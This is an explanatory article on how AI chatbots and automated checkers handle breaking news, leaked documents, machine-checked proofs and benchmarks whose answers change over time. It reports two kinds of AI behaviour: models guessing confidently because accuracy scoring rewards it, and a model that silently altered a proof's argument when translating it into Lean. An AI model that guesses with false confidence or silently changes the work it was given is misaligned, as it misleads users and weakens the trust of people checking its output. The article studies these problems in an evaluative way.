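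OpenFC averaged 70% accuracy across six collections, and GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's own search tool averaged 65%. The comparison is loose because the paper describes the date limit and blocked sites only for systems that shared OpenFC's tools. Both systems also have a weakness that the averages don't show. The next table shows how often each system recognised each verdict on 500 claims from AVeriTeC, which draws on the work of 50 fact-checking organisations.

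| Correct verdict | OpenFC recognised it | GPT-5.4 with search recognised it |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 75% | 82% |
| Refuted | 89% | 90% |
| Conflicting evidence | 26% | 3% |
| Not enough evidence | 11% | 20% |

When the right verdict was "not enough evidence", both systems usually gave a different one. Two older designs, ClaimCheck and DEFAME, got more than half of these cases right but used the verdict far too often. Only 9% of ClaimCheck's "not enough evidence" verdicts and 15% of DEFAME's were correct.

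Access to search made GPT-5.4 less likely to identify claims that lacked sufficient evidence. The share it identified fell by between 3 and 14 percentage points on all four collections that had a verdict for such claims. Similarly, NewsGuard's audits found that chatbots stopped declining to answer after they gained web access. One possible reason is that a search nearly always returns something on the subject, and a model can wrongly treat related text as evidence about the claim.

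A system can also get a high overall score while almost never answering "not enough evidence", because that verdict is rare in the test collections. Only 282 of AVeriTeC's 3,068 training claims have it. Wang and colleagues gave these claims one and a half times the normal weight in training, because otherwise the model learned almost nothing from them. In the first hour of a news story, "not enough evidence" would often be the right verdict, so an average of 70% is a poor guide to how well OpenFC would do then.

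### Abstaining as a decision

A chatbot without enough evidence can abstain or guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a choice that depends on the penalty for being wrong. It proposes giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is a confidence threshold stated in the instructions.

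If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when the model's confidence, *p*, is greater than the threshold, *t*, so the model should answer only then. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. (The paper gives it as 2, but its formula gives 3.) If a model is 60% confident that a ferry has sunk, its expected score for saying so is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain.

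Ordinary accuracy scoring reverses that advice. A right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, so the same guess has an expected score of 0.6, compared with 0 for "I don't know". A model can never do better by abstaining, however unsure it is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide an admission of ignorance could still score lower than an answer with invented details. Similarly, one of the two main measures in Luo and colleagues' video study counted uncertain answers from general-purpose models as errors.

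Some of the tendency to guess comes from pretraining. If a fact follows no pattern and appears only once in the training data, as someone's birthday might, the model has little to learn it from. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a fifth of the facts that follow no pattern appear only once, a well-calibrated pretrained model will get at least roughly a fifth of the questions about patternless facts wrong. Facts from the last weeks before a cutoff are more likely to appear only once because people have had little time to write about them.

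Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because accuracy scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) notes that the problem persists even in the most advanced models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions can't be answered however capable the model is. A question about an unreported event is one example.

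*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposes training models to report their confidence accurately. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and its reward depends on correctness and the Brier score, which is the squared difference between *q* and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If a right answer earns 1 point and the Brier score is always subtracted, the model does best by stating its true confidence *p*. Its expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model gains nothing by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. For breaking news, a model trained this way could rate a report as about 60% likely to be true, instead of either asserting it or abstaining.

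### The cost of saying nothing

One objection to rewarding abstention is that a chatbot could avoid every error by never answering. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does simple arithmetic and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It would never invent anything, but it would be useless for news because its list couldn't include this morning's events.

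With the 75% threshold applied to the BBC news test, and every wrong answer counted as an assertion, Gemini 3 Flash would score 82 points per 100 questions, GPT-5 would score 40 and GPT-4o mini would score −24. A chatbot that always abstained would score 0, which is better than GPT-4o mini but far worse than the other two, so the scoring still strongly rewards a good chatbot for answering.

The more serious problem is that the scheme doesn't penalize abstention. If someone near the coast asks whether there is a tsunami warning, "I don't know" could delay their escape. Suppose abstaining loses *c* points and a wrong answer loses *k*. Answering then gives a better expected score than abstaining when *p* is above (*k* − *c*)/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, a penalty of 1 for abstaining lowers the threshold from 75% to 50%. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty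 would reflect real harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm varies with the question and the user. They prefer a stated threshold, even a somewhat arbitrary one, because everyone can then see what the test rewards.

A chatbot can also abstain on the main claim and still be useful. It may be only 60% confident that a ferry has sunk but 99% confident that the coastguard has sent out rescue boats. It can report the rescue boats, say that nobody has confirmed a sinking and tell the user where an announcement would appear. The threshold applies to each statement separately, so the user gets every statement that passes.

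### What developers tell their models

Anthropic instructs Claude Opus 5 to neither confirm nor deny later events when it can't search, which amounts to a verdict of "not enough evidence". OpenAI set out a more general preference in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. In 2025 it summarised that preference, writing that it is better for a model to indicate uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong.

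The two instructions would help with different mistakes. A general preference for expressing uncertainty depends on the model detecting its own uncertainty, and ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture contained no sign of doubt. Anthropic's rule depends on dates, so it can apply even when the model is confident in its answer. But the model still has to identify that a question is about a recent event, which is harder when the question contains no date.

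Google suggests wording to restrict Gemini 3 Flash to a set of documents. Under that wording, any fact missing from the documents counts as "completely untruthful", which conflicts with both instructions and with LLMpedia's rule.

Anthropic's instruction is for a model that can't search. A model that has searched and found nothing needs further guidance on whether the lack of results is evidence against the claim. A developer could tell it to say what it searched for, estimate whether the event would have been covered by now, and search again in the local language before treating missing coverage as evidence.

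### Answers that carry a date

Because a verdict depends on the available evidence, it can change without anyone having made a mistake. Glockner and colleagues examined 100 false claims by hand and found five that had become accurate after people first made them. The supporting evidence dated from that later time, so a checker that ignored dates could have marked the original fact checks as wrong. Saeed and Razniewski similarly warn that a claim they couldn't verify in early 2026 may later prove true or false.

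A chatbot can give an "as of" time with its answer, such as "As of 14:00, the coastguard has not confirmed a sinking." The time should be that of the latest evidence rather than the search. If the chatbot searches at 14:00 and the newest relevant page is from 09:00, "as of 14:00" makes the answer look five hours more recent than it is.

Some verdicts also go out of date faster than others. "Not enough evidence" about a ferry may need another check within the hour, because coverage of a real sinking would appear quickly. The same verdict about a worker's injury could stand for weeks. Once the coastguard confirms the sinking, that part of the answer is unlikely to change, but the reported number of people on board might. A developer who stores answers for reuse could set a separate expiry time for each claim, based on how soon new evidence is likely to appear.

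When a chatbot revises an answer, it should say why. A death toll might rise from 12 to 19 because rescuers found more bodies or because the first figure came from a misread document. The earlier report was a mistake only in the second case, and anyone who repeated it needs to know. The studies of automated checkers described here score one verdict per claim, so they don't show how well these systems update their answers or explain the changes.

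## Claims about unpublished material

More searching can't settle a claim about a private document or an unreleased result, and waiting may not either. By contrast, a chatbot can recheck a report of a sinking ferry an hour later, when someone will probably have published more.

By June 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had found an attack on HAWK, a scheme for signing digital documents that was a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic published the attack on 28 July in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). According to the company newsletter qtonicquantum, HAWK's designers had known about the attack since June, and the scheme was withdrawn 17 hours after publication. A chatbot that searched for HAWK in early July would have learned from good sources that the scheme had passed two rounds of expert review, but an answer based on those sources would have overstated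 its security.

### Content, authenticity and truth

Suppose someone gives a chatbot a leaked memo in which a car maker's chief engineer warns that a brake part cracks in cold weather. A question about this memo can involve three claims.

| Claim | Question | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the memo contain this warning? | Reading the memo |
| Authenticity | Did the chief engineer write it? | A signature, the company's mail records or the engineer's confirmation |
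| Truth | Does the part crack in the cold? | Testing the part |

Whether a document is authentic is a separate question from whether its claims are true. An engineer could have written a memo about a fault and been mistaken, or a forger could have invented the memo after hearing about a real fault. In 2017, BuzzFeed published a dossier of allegations about Donald Trump and Russia. The dossier was authentic in that Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, had compiled it. But Nieman Reports' *The Ethics of Leaks* notes that BuzzFeed posted it despite scepticism that any of the scandalous information was true.

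A chatbot that writes "a leaked memo reveals that the part cracks" asserts that the memo is genuine, that it says the part cracks, and that the part does crack. It could instead report the memo's warning and add that it can't tell who wrote the memo and has found no test of the part.

### Asking for the document

Anyone who gets an AI answer about a private document should first ask for the document, or at least the relevant passage, because a model that never received the file can still produce a plausible summary of it. A reader who has the file can search it for each quotation and check what it says.

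An owner who can't release the document to everyone can sometimes show it to people both sides trust, as Anthropic did with HAWK's authors. Everyone else then depends on those readers' competence and independence, but no longer has to rely on the owner alone.

The original file also matters for the later checks. Text pasted into a chatbot loses its email headers and file history, so the chatbot can't use them to authenticate the memo.

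### Signatures and provenance records

A provenance record describes where a file came from and what has happened to it since. Many emails carry one without their senders knowing. Under DKIM, the sending mail server computes a short code, or hash, from the message and some of its headers, signs the hash with a private key, and adds the signature to the headers. Anyone with the original email can fetch the matching public key from the sender's domain and test the signature, which fails if the signed text has changed.

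Jeremy Merrill of ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, explained how his team used DKIM and a related system, ARC, on emails from Marc Kasowitz, then Trump's lawyer. Freethought Blogs' *How do you tell if leaked emails are genuine?* (2017) quotes Merrill as saying the method takes a little command-line work and "maybe a little coaxing of your source". The source may have to supply the original message, because a screenshot or printout doesn't carry a testable signature.

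A valid DKIM signature is strong evidence that the domain's server sent the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts. It doesn't show who sent the message, since someone could have used a stolen password, or whether the message is true. A failed test is weaker evidence of forgery, because forwarding can alter a genuine email and domains retire old keys.

To timestamp a file, its owner registers the file's hash with an outside service, which can later confirm that this exact file existed by that date. Hepp (2026), in *When a Leaked Document Is Called a Fake*, recommends this for newsrooms accused of altering a leak. Hepp writes for OriginStamp, a timestamping company, so he has an interest in the advice. A timestamp refutes the accusation that someone edited the file after the registered date, but it doesn't show that the file is authentic, because a forger can get a valid timestamp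 for a forgery.

### How reporters authenticate a leak

Most leaked files have no usable signature, so reporters look for details they can check that a forger would be unlikely to know. They might call people named in a customer database and ask whether their entries are right, or compare a meeting mentioned in an email with a private calendar. Matches with public information count for less, because a forger would start from public information.

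Checking a sample can show that most of a large leak is real without showing that all of it is. Suppose someone plants ten false emails among 9,990 real ones. A reporter who checks 50 emails at random has only about a 5% chance of picking a false one (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). If a story depends on one email, the reporter needs to authenticate that email.

The source's motive also matters, but the reporter may not know it. In a talk summarised by ResponseSource, the journalist Micah Lee said that reporters often don't know which hacker they are dealing with, and that state-sponsored hackers commonly leak data to push an agenda. He didn't think this made the data less newsworthy, and advised reporters to state their doubts in the story. The Intercept (2023) includes the documents and emails that Russian military hackers stole before the 2016 US election in its list of leaks that changed history. A hostile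 source can do damage with real documents by choosing which ones to release, and signatures on the released emails would not reveal what the hackers held back.

A chatbot can pull names, dates and places out of thousands of files and compare them with public records, but someone still has to call the people named.

### Working out the answer again

A checker can sometimes test a calculation by deriving the result again, without establishing who wrote it. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems and their solutions from experts in theoretical physics for *TheoPhysEval*. Many were variations on published work, such as moving a black-hole calculation from five dimensions to four. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less to solve.

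The researchers turned the answers into numbers that a model couldn't easily guess. They then gave the problems to five AI agents, once with web search and once without.

| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

At first, GPT-6 Astra seemed to have made several more errors. When the researchers consulted the experts, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' own solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer. An unpublished solution may have had no careful reader except its author. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) likewise describes expert re-grading that exposed broken evaluations.

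If an AI answer and an expert's solution disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Agreement is strong evidence that both are right if the two derivations are independent, since solvers who make different mistakes will rarely arrive at the same long number. They could still agree because they made the same mistake. For example, if two solvers both get the right answer 81% of the time and both make the same mistake 3% of the time, they are right in about 96% of the cases where they agree (0.81/0.84). Requiring an answer with more digits wouldn't raise that figure.

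The models sometimes made the same mistakes. On the black-hole problem, Gemini and GLM both relied on a published paper whose formulas hold only in five dimensions. Without web access, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek all calculated lengths where the problem called for areas. Some of the experts had also used AI tools to solve their problems, so a few of the reference solutions may not be fully independent of the models. The study describes rechecking answers that differed from the experts' solutions, which wouldn't catch a mistake made by both the expert and the model.

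A correct number also doesn't show that the reasoning behind it is sound. Chandra and colleagues graded only final answers. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, is based on the premise that numerical agreement alone doesn't show that an analytical argument is valid. This may not matter to an engineer who needs one number, but a physicist who wants to reuse the method has to read the derivation.

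Readers can test other results directly. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack on HAWK cut the estimated work of recovering a key for the smallest version, HAWK-256, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, or about 275 billion. That is few enough to run, so a sceptic can generate a new key and check whether the attack recovers it. For HAWK-512, the estimate fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸. Nobody can run that many steps, so anyone relying on that estimate has to trust the analysis.

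### What a proof checker settles

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in Lean, a programming language for definitions, theorems and proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, accepts a proof only if each step follows, so the reader doesn't have to trust the person or model that wrote it. According to Lean's manual, the check is meaningful only if the formal theorem means what people intended.

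Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows how easily a formal statement can differ from the theorem it is meant to express. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n of at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version stated for natural numbers is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept this version as a well-formed statement but reject any proof of it. A slip that made a theorem easier than intended would be more dangerous, because Lean could then accept a proof of the wrong statement.

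Readers also have to check which theorem the code proves. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Xena reports that 290 theorems come with Lean code, and that in about 38 of those cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. The paper on Lech's conjecture, for example, comes with a Lean proof of one of its corollaries. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code proved the main theorem, but someone who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did.

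A written proof may differ from the Lean proof even when both reach the same theorem. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement about a cubic polynomial, with a proof that factorised the polynomial incorrectly, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model corrected the factorisation without saying so and returned a valid proof. The researchers also found that some steps in OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, differ from those in its Lean code. The theorem stands, but anyone who wants to reuse an intermediate result from the paper should check that the code proves that exact version.

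Comparing a theorem with its formal version takes rare expertise. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026. The Lean proofs were 379 times as long as the statements a person needed to read. But the statements introduced 218 definitions of their own instead of using those in Lean's standard library, and someone has to compare each one with its usual meaning.

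One of the ten results was a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns the relation between groups and certain algebras. Within a day, a critique of doubtful origin claimed that the groups in the proof lacked a required property. Some people tried to settle the dispute by asking language models which side was right. Kallel and El Louadi report that the formal theorem includes the property and defines it in the standard way. If so, Lean would have rejected a proof for groups without it, and a critic would have to find fault with some other definition. Their account suggests that machine checking could resolve the dispute, although they present it as a case where it couldn't.

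### The lattice results

On 16 November 2026, Anthropic gave several cryptographers unpublished results on lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. Its security depends on problems about lattices, or regular grids of points, that become very hard when the grid has hundreds of dimensions. Two weeks later, Anthropic published four papers with Lean proofs. That same day, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gave the verdict of a panel of cryptographers.

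The main result was a quantum algorithm for attacking structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make them more efficient to use. For a fixed number of components, each of size n, the algorithm runs in n^O(log n) time, which grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected for such problems.

The formula describes how the number of quantum operations grows with n, but doesn't give the number for any particular n. With n = 256, the value in the current US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, n^(log₂ n) is 2⁶⁴. But the "O" allows any constant to multiply the exponent, and a constant of 16 would raise the number to 2¹⁰²⁴. The panel estimated the actual number with help from AI models and found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations would be far too few for the smallest versions of the standards. The standards reach higher security levels by adding components while n stays at 256, so the formula doesn't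 describe how they grow.

| Question | What settles it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do the formal theorems follow from their definitions? | Lean | Yes |
| Do the theorems match the papers? | Readers who compare them | Anthropic lists the departures |
| Does the attack break the current standards? | The panel's cost estimate | No |
| Will researchers improve the attack? | Expert judgement | Probably, but perhaps not enough to threaten the standards |
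| Should organisations keep adopting the standards? | Expert judgement | Yes, at the highest security level they can support |

The computer scientist Richard DeMillo makes the second and third points in Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), and contrasts them with news coverage about cracking advanced encryption. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) agrees with the panel that no practical attack exists. He advises organisations that already use the standards to do nothing for now, since replacing keys in a hurry could introduce mistakes.

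Anthropic also reported that it had found no better attack on the main lattice systems using ordinary computers. No proof can back this up, because the result depends on how hard Anthropic looked. The panel asked AI companies to disclose what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. Without those details, readers can't tell whether a company searched for a month or an afternoon.

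An earlier case shows how much work the Lean proofs saved. On 10 April 2024, Chen (2024) announced in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* a quantum algorithm that would have threatened lattice cryptography more broadly. There was no machine-checked proof, so experts had to check the argument by hand. By 20 April, a member of the Lean community (2024) had reported a bug that Chen didn't know how to fix. In 2026, because they had the Lean proofs, the cryptographers could spend their two weeks working out what resources the newer algorithm would need to run.

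### When a consistent account is wrong

A leaked memo or a report of a private conversation has no proof to check. Someone who can't get the document may instead ask the chatbot about it repeatedly and look for contradictions, reasoning that an invented story is hard to keep consistent, so a consistent account is probably reliable.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, developed the sound part of this idea. To find errors where nobody could judge whether an answer was correct, they looked for answers that couldn't all be right, which meant at least one was wrong. A chess engine gave opposing valuations to equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get better and then worse, although a record can only improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to their criminal record.

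Getting the same answer in repeated runs doesn't show that it is correct, because a model can make the same mistake every time. In the physics test, Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same wrong conclusion about how fast a series converges in both of its runs, and GLM 5.3 twice treated one problem as equivalent to a different one. Comparing the two runs would have made these errors look more credible. Two of Opus's other errors appeared in only one run, so a comparison could have caught them. One was taking its starting data from a published paper instead of from the question. Four examples are too few to estimate how often comparing runs helps, and the runs also differed in whether the agent could search the web.

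The value of a passed check depends on how often false accounts pass it. Suppose an account has an even chance of being true, and true accounts pass 95% of the time. A pass raises the probability that the account is true to 83% if 20% of false accounts pass, but only to 51% if 90% of them do.

Asking again in the same conversation is close to the second case, because the model's earlier answers are part of its input and it can repeat them. Asking in separate conversations is a better test, and so is asking questions that approach the claim from another direction. A physicist might ask what the formula gives in a special case with a known answer. Someone asking about the brake memo could ask which test produced the warning, when it took place and which laboratory ran it, and then call the laboratory.

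## Testing systems when the answer key is missing or still changing

Asking a chatbot about the same claim in several ways can expose a false account, but it doesn't produce a score. To compare chatbots, a tester needs an answer key, but in a developing story the correct answer can change several times in a day.

### One death toll, three answer keys

A magnitude 7.7 earthquake struck Myanmar on 28 March 2025. The head of the military government announced at least 144 deaths that day and said he expected more (Khaosod English, *Death Toll in Myanmar Expected to Rise, At Least 144 Killed*, 2025). On 29 March the official count rose from 1,002 to 1,644 within hours (Saksornchai, 2025). The reported toll was more than 1,700 on 31 March (Fortune, 2025) and 2,719 on 1 April (Burke, *Myanmar death toll continues to rise following earthquake*, 2025). It reached 2,886 by 8am on 2 April (Eleven Myanmar,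 *Earthquake death toll rises to 2,886 as rescue efforts continue*, 2025), 3,085 on 3 April (Berry, *Myanmar earthquake death toll passes 3,000*, 2025) and 3,471 on 6 April (Saudi Gazette, *Death toll from Myanmar earthquake rises to 3,471*, 2025).

Suppose three chatbots answer the question "How many people has the earthquake in Myanmar killed?" on the evening of 1 April, and a tester scores them on 6 April. The tester could check the answers against the first published figure, the latest figure, or the best figure available when the question was asked.

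| Answer on 1 April | First figure (144) | Latest figure (3,471) | Best figure at the time (2,719) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2,719 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 3,471 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

One chatbot gave the figure 3,471 on 1 April, before anyone had published it, so it must have guessed. Yet it is the only chatbot that is right if answers are graded against the latest figure. If they are graded against the first figure, a careful chatbot that gave the newest official count every day would be right on 28 March and wrong after that.

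The first published figure is a good answer key for statistics such as inflation, which an agency publishes on a fixed day and may revise months later. FinDendro uses the first figure for that reason. But a death toll's first figure is a poor key, because it comes out when rescuers have barely started counting.

The latest figure suits questions about the final outcome, such as how many people the earthquake killed in total. However, a stored answer can go from right to wrong each time someone scores it again. Sources may also never agree on a single figure. The military government's count, which covered only the areas it controlled, later reached 3,770, while two Burmese news organisations, the Democratic Voice of Burma and Mizzima, counted 4,549 and 5,352.

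The fairest answer key for a chatbot that answers questions on the day is the best figure available at the time. It also takes the most work, because the tester has to record what was available at each moment. On 1 April, The Journal's *Death toll from earthquake rises to more than 2,700 people in Myanmar* (2025) gave 2,719 deaths in its text but 2,056 in the line under its headline, probably left over from an earlier version. A chatbot that read only the top of the page could have given the lower number and linked to a real article. The tester could allow for this by accepting any official count from the previous 12 hours, but on 29 March that would have meant accepting both 1,002 and 1,644.

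Test writers can keep an answer from changing by specifying a source and a cutoff date in the question. "How many deaths had Myanmar's military government reported by the end of 1 April?" has one fixed answer. But a test made up only of such questions can't show whether a chatbot warns people that a count is incomplete, which may matter more to them than the exact number. Graders can check for this by giving separate points for the figure, its date, its source and a warning that it will probably rise. "2,719" would then score one point out of four, while "At least 2,719 as of 1 April, according to the military government, and probably more" would score all four.

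### Tests built from the news

Researchers have built several tests from recent news, and most avoid answers that change. RealTimeQA's news quizzes yield only about ten questions per release. FreshQA keeps the same 600 questions and updates the answers, many of which change slowly. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) report in *LIVENEWSBENCH* that Gemini 3 Pro, without any web access, got 74% of FreshQA's questions right, and even 47% of the fast-changing ones. FreshQA has therefore become a weak test of whether a model can find new information.

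LiveNewsBench generates its questions automatically, in four steps.

1. Software takes major events from Wikipedia's current events pages and looks for articles about them in about 100 news outlets, published between three days before the event and 11 days after it.
2. GPT-5.1 reads the articles on each event, about five on average, and writes a question that requires more than one of them.
3. GPT-5.1 answers the question again from the same articles. The question survives only if the two answers match.
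4. A person checks the surviving questions and accepts or rejects each one. In practice, the checker rejected about 15%.

Zhang and colleagues continued until they had 200 checked questions about events in November and December 2025. They gave each model up to five searches and five page visits per question, then repeated the test without web access.

| Model | With search | Without search |
|---|---|---|
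| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 84.5% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.5% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 49.5% | 3.5% |

Some correct answers without search were informed guesses. For example, when asked which US agency had attacked a Venezuelan dock, several models chose the CIA because of its history of covert operations.

Scores with search depend heavily on the software around the model. GPT-5.2's score rose from 74% to 90% when it used OpenAI's own search service, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 82% to 40% with Anthropic's search service. Kimi K2 Thinking scored only 48%, partly because it wrote its search commands in the wrong format in 44% of cases. Allowing more searches didn't always help. Claude's score fell from 82% with five searches to 67% with seven, a larger drop than chance would normally produce with 200 questions.

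The instructions to GPT-5.1 rule out any question whose correct answer may change over time, so the Myanmar death toll would not have qualified. The matching-answers check probably also removes disputed facts, since a model that reads conflicting articles twice is more likely to reach two different answers. LiveNewsBench therefore measures how well a system finds recent facts that have settled, and even a score of 90% is no evidence of how well it handles unsettled events. Zhang and colleagues chose this restriction to make scoring easier, and they are working on an extension with questions whose answers change.

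Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DailyReport*, tested longer answers, which have no single correct version. Experts wrote 150 requests based on trending topics and user comments on platforms such as Facebook, Reddit and Weibo. One request was to list the Chinese universities in the 2026 QS top 100 and analyse their strengths and weaknesses. The researchers split each request into subtasks and wrote 3,546 scoring criteria. The score for a subtask is

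instructions followed × (factual accuracy + soundness of reasoning) / 2

with each part between 0 and 1. An answer that lists the right universities (1), gets 80% of its facts right (0.8) and reasons only partly well (0.5) scores 0.65. If it lists the wrong universities, it scores zero, however accurate its analysis of them is.

Han and colleagues tested 17 systems. GPT-5.4 with search did best, scoring 98% for following instructions and 84% for factual accuracy. The other systems also followed instructions well, but their factual accuracy was as low as 61%. The researchers combined the subtask scores into an overall rating from 1 (unhelpful) to 4 (perfect), using the task writers' estimates of how much each subtask would matter to a user. GPT-5.4 got 2.89. Because the rating depends on those estimates, it is a prediction of user satisfaction rather than a measurement.

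DailyReport uses another model, Gemini 3 Flash, to extract the factual claims from an answer and check each one with a web search. This can work without a prepared key, but the grader may check an answer against figures published after it was written. If a chatbot wrote "2,719 people have died" on 1 April and the grader searched on 6 April, the grader could mark the answer wrong even if it was correct when written. Giving the grader the time of the answer and copies of the pages available then would avoid this.

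### When it happened and when someone announced it

A chatbot can find all the right pages and still misjudge the order of events, because a news report has its own date as well as the dates of the events it describes. Between two announcements on 29 March, the official toll in Myanmar rose by 642. Most of those people had probably died the day before, when the buildings fell. A chatbot that said 642 people died that Saturday afternoon would be confusing when the deaths were announced with when they happened.

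An announcement may also come before the event it describes, or the event may never happen. On the same day, Myanmar's shadow government, which opposes the military, announced a partial ceasefire so that relief could reach survivors. Its statement was good evidence that it had promised a ceasefire, but only later reports could show whether the fighting had stopped. Similarly, Trump suggested that Delcy Rodríguez had been sworn in as Venezuela's interim president before it had happened. A useful test question would give a model such reports and ask what had actually happened by a certain hour.

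Existing tests cover part of this skill. TRAM and TimeBench, both from 2024, include questions about the order and duration of events. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that people did much better on them than models. Current models may have narrowed the gap.

### Answering from a past date

A harder task for a model is to answer as someone would have on a past date, without using anything learned later. Researchers need models to do this when they test AI forecasters on past events or ask how a decision looked at the time. ExAnte measures how often models fail at this.

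Liu and colleagues treat a model's knowledge of how an event turned out as leakage only if the model uses it in an answer that should exclude it. For the questions about share prices and event dates, they therefore first asked each model without any date limit, then measured leakage only where the model could give the answer.

The test has four tasks, in which a model has to predict a share price one year ahead, give the date of an unexpected event that hasn't happened yet, list facts about a topic, or name important research papers. A share price prediction within 3% of the real price counts as leakage, so an occasional good forecast will count too. The table shows how often later knowledge appeared when the prompt only set a past date, and when it also included an instruction not to use later information.

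| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 87% → 7% | 87% → 44% | 36% → 6% |
| Event dates, from a week before | 67% → 38% | 60% → 27% | 97% → 98% |
| Facts about a topic | 13% → 10% | 20% → 21% | 14% → 14% |
| Research papers | 82% → 86% | 66% → 81% | 78% → 77% |

The instruction almost eliminated leakage from GPT-4o's share price predictions, but it also made them much worse. Their average distance from human analysts' forecasts rose from 72 to 491 dollars, so the model had replaced remembered prices with poor guesses. For research papers, the instruction didn't help any of the models much. Liu and colleagues suggest that models learn a paper's topic better than its publication date.

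Leakage was also higher when the chosen date was closer to the event. When the prompt only set a date, GPT-4o gave the true date of 67% of events if the chosen date was a week before the event, 34% if it was a month before and 12% if it was a year before.

The event-date questions are flawed because each one describes the event. Asking someone in advance when a ship will run aground and kill 32 people tells them that it will happen. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by accepting only abstention, but that makes the task unlike ordinary forecasting. One of their printed examples sets the date to 28 January 2012 and asks about the cruise ship *Costa Concordia*, which had already run aground on 13 January, so giving the correct date wouldn't be leakage.

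Newer models do better but still include later knowledge in their answers. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, used the same kind of question with dates set one, 14 and 30 days before the event. On average, later knowledge appeared in 21% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers, 22% of GPT-5.4's and 42% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. When the date was one day before the event, the rates ranged from 44% to 50%.

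The wording of the prompt also affected leakage. "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" produced less of it than "Assume today is May 1, 2009". The instruction worked better before the question than after it. Ding and colleagues conclude that prompts push a model towards a period without making it check each fact against the date.

They therefore trained models to do that checking. Each training example contained a question, a cutoff date and a proposed answer. The model learned to explain which facts came after the cutoff, then judge whether the answer was acceptable. GPT-5.4 wrote the example explanations for training. At test time, the trained model answered the question without writing a critique first.

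| Model and task | Before training | After training on critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, event dates | 76.75% | 0.75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, event dates | 69.80% | 5.80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, facts about a topic | 21.82% | 14.04% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, facts about a topic | 23.34% | 11.76% |

The fall to 0.75% is less impressive than it looks because every event-date question sets its cutoff before the event, so a model that learned to refuse all such questions would have no leakage. Adding questions with a cutoff after the event, which the model should answer, would show whether it had learned to do this. The second task is better evidence because the model still has to produce facts. Accuracy on that task rose from 62% to 66% for the smaller model and from 69% to 74% for the larger one, so the training did more than teach refusal.

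Prompting a model to recall something before it answers requires no training. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* tested this approach on 900 historical events from the 13th century onward. Each prompt gave Llama-3.3-70B a cutoff between zero and nine years before an event, then asked whether the event had ever occurred. The model correctly answered "no" 72% of the time with a plain cutoff instruction, and 89.5% of the time when it first restated the cutoff and then recalled a relevant dated fact. Because "no" was the right answer to every question with a cutoff, part of the gain could come from the model answering "no" more readily.

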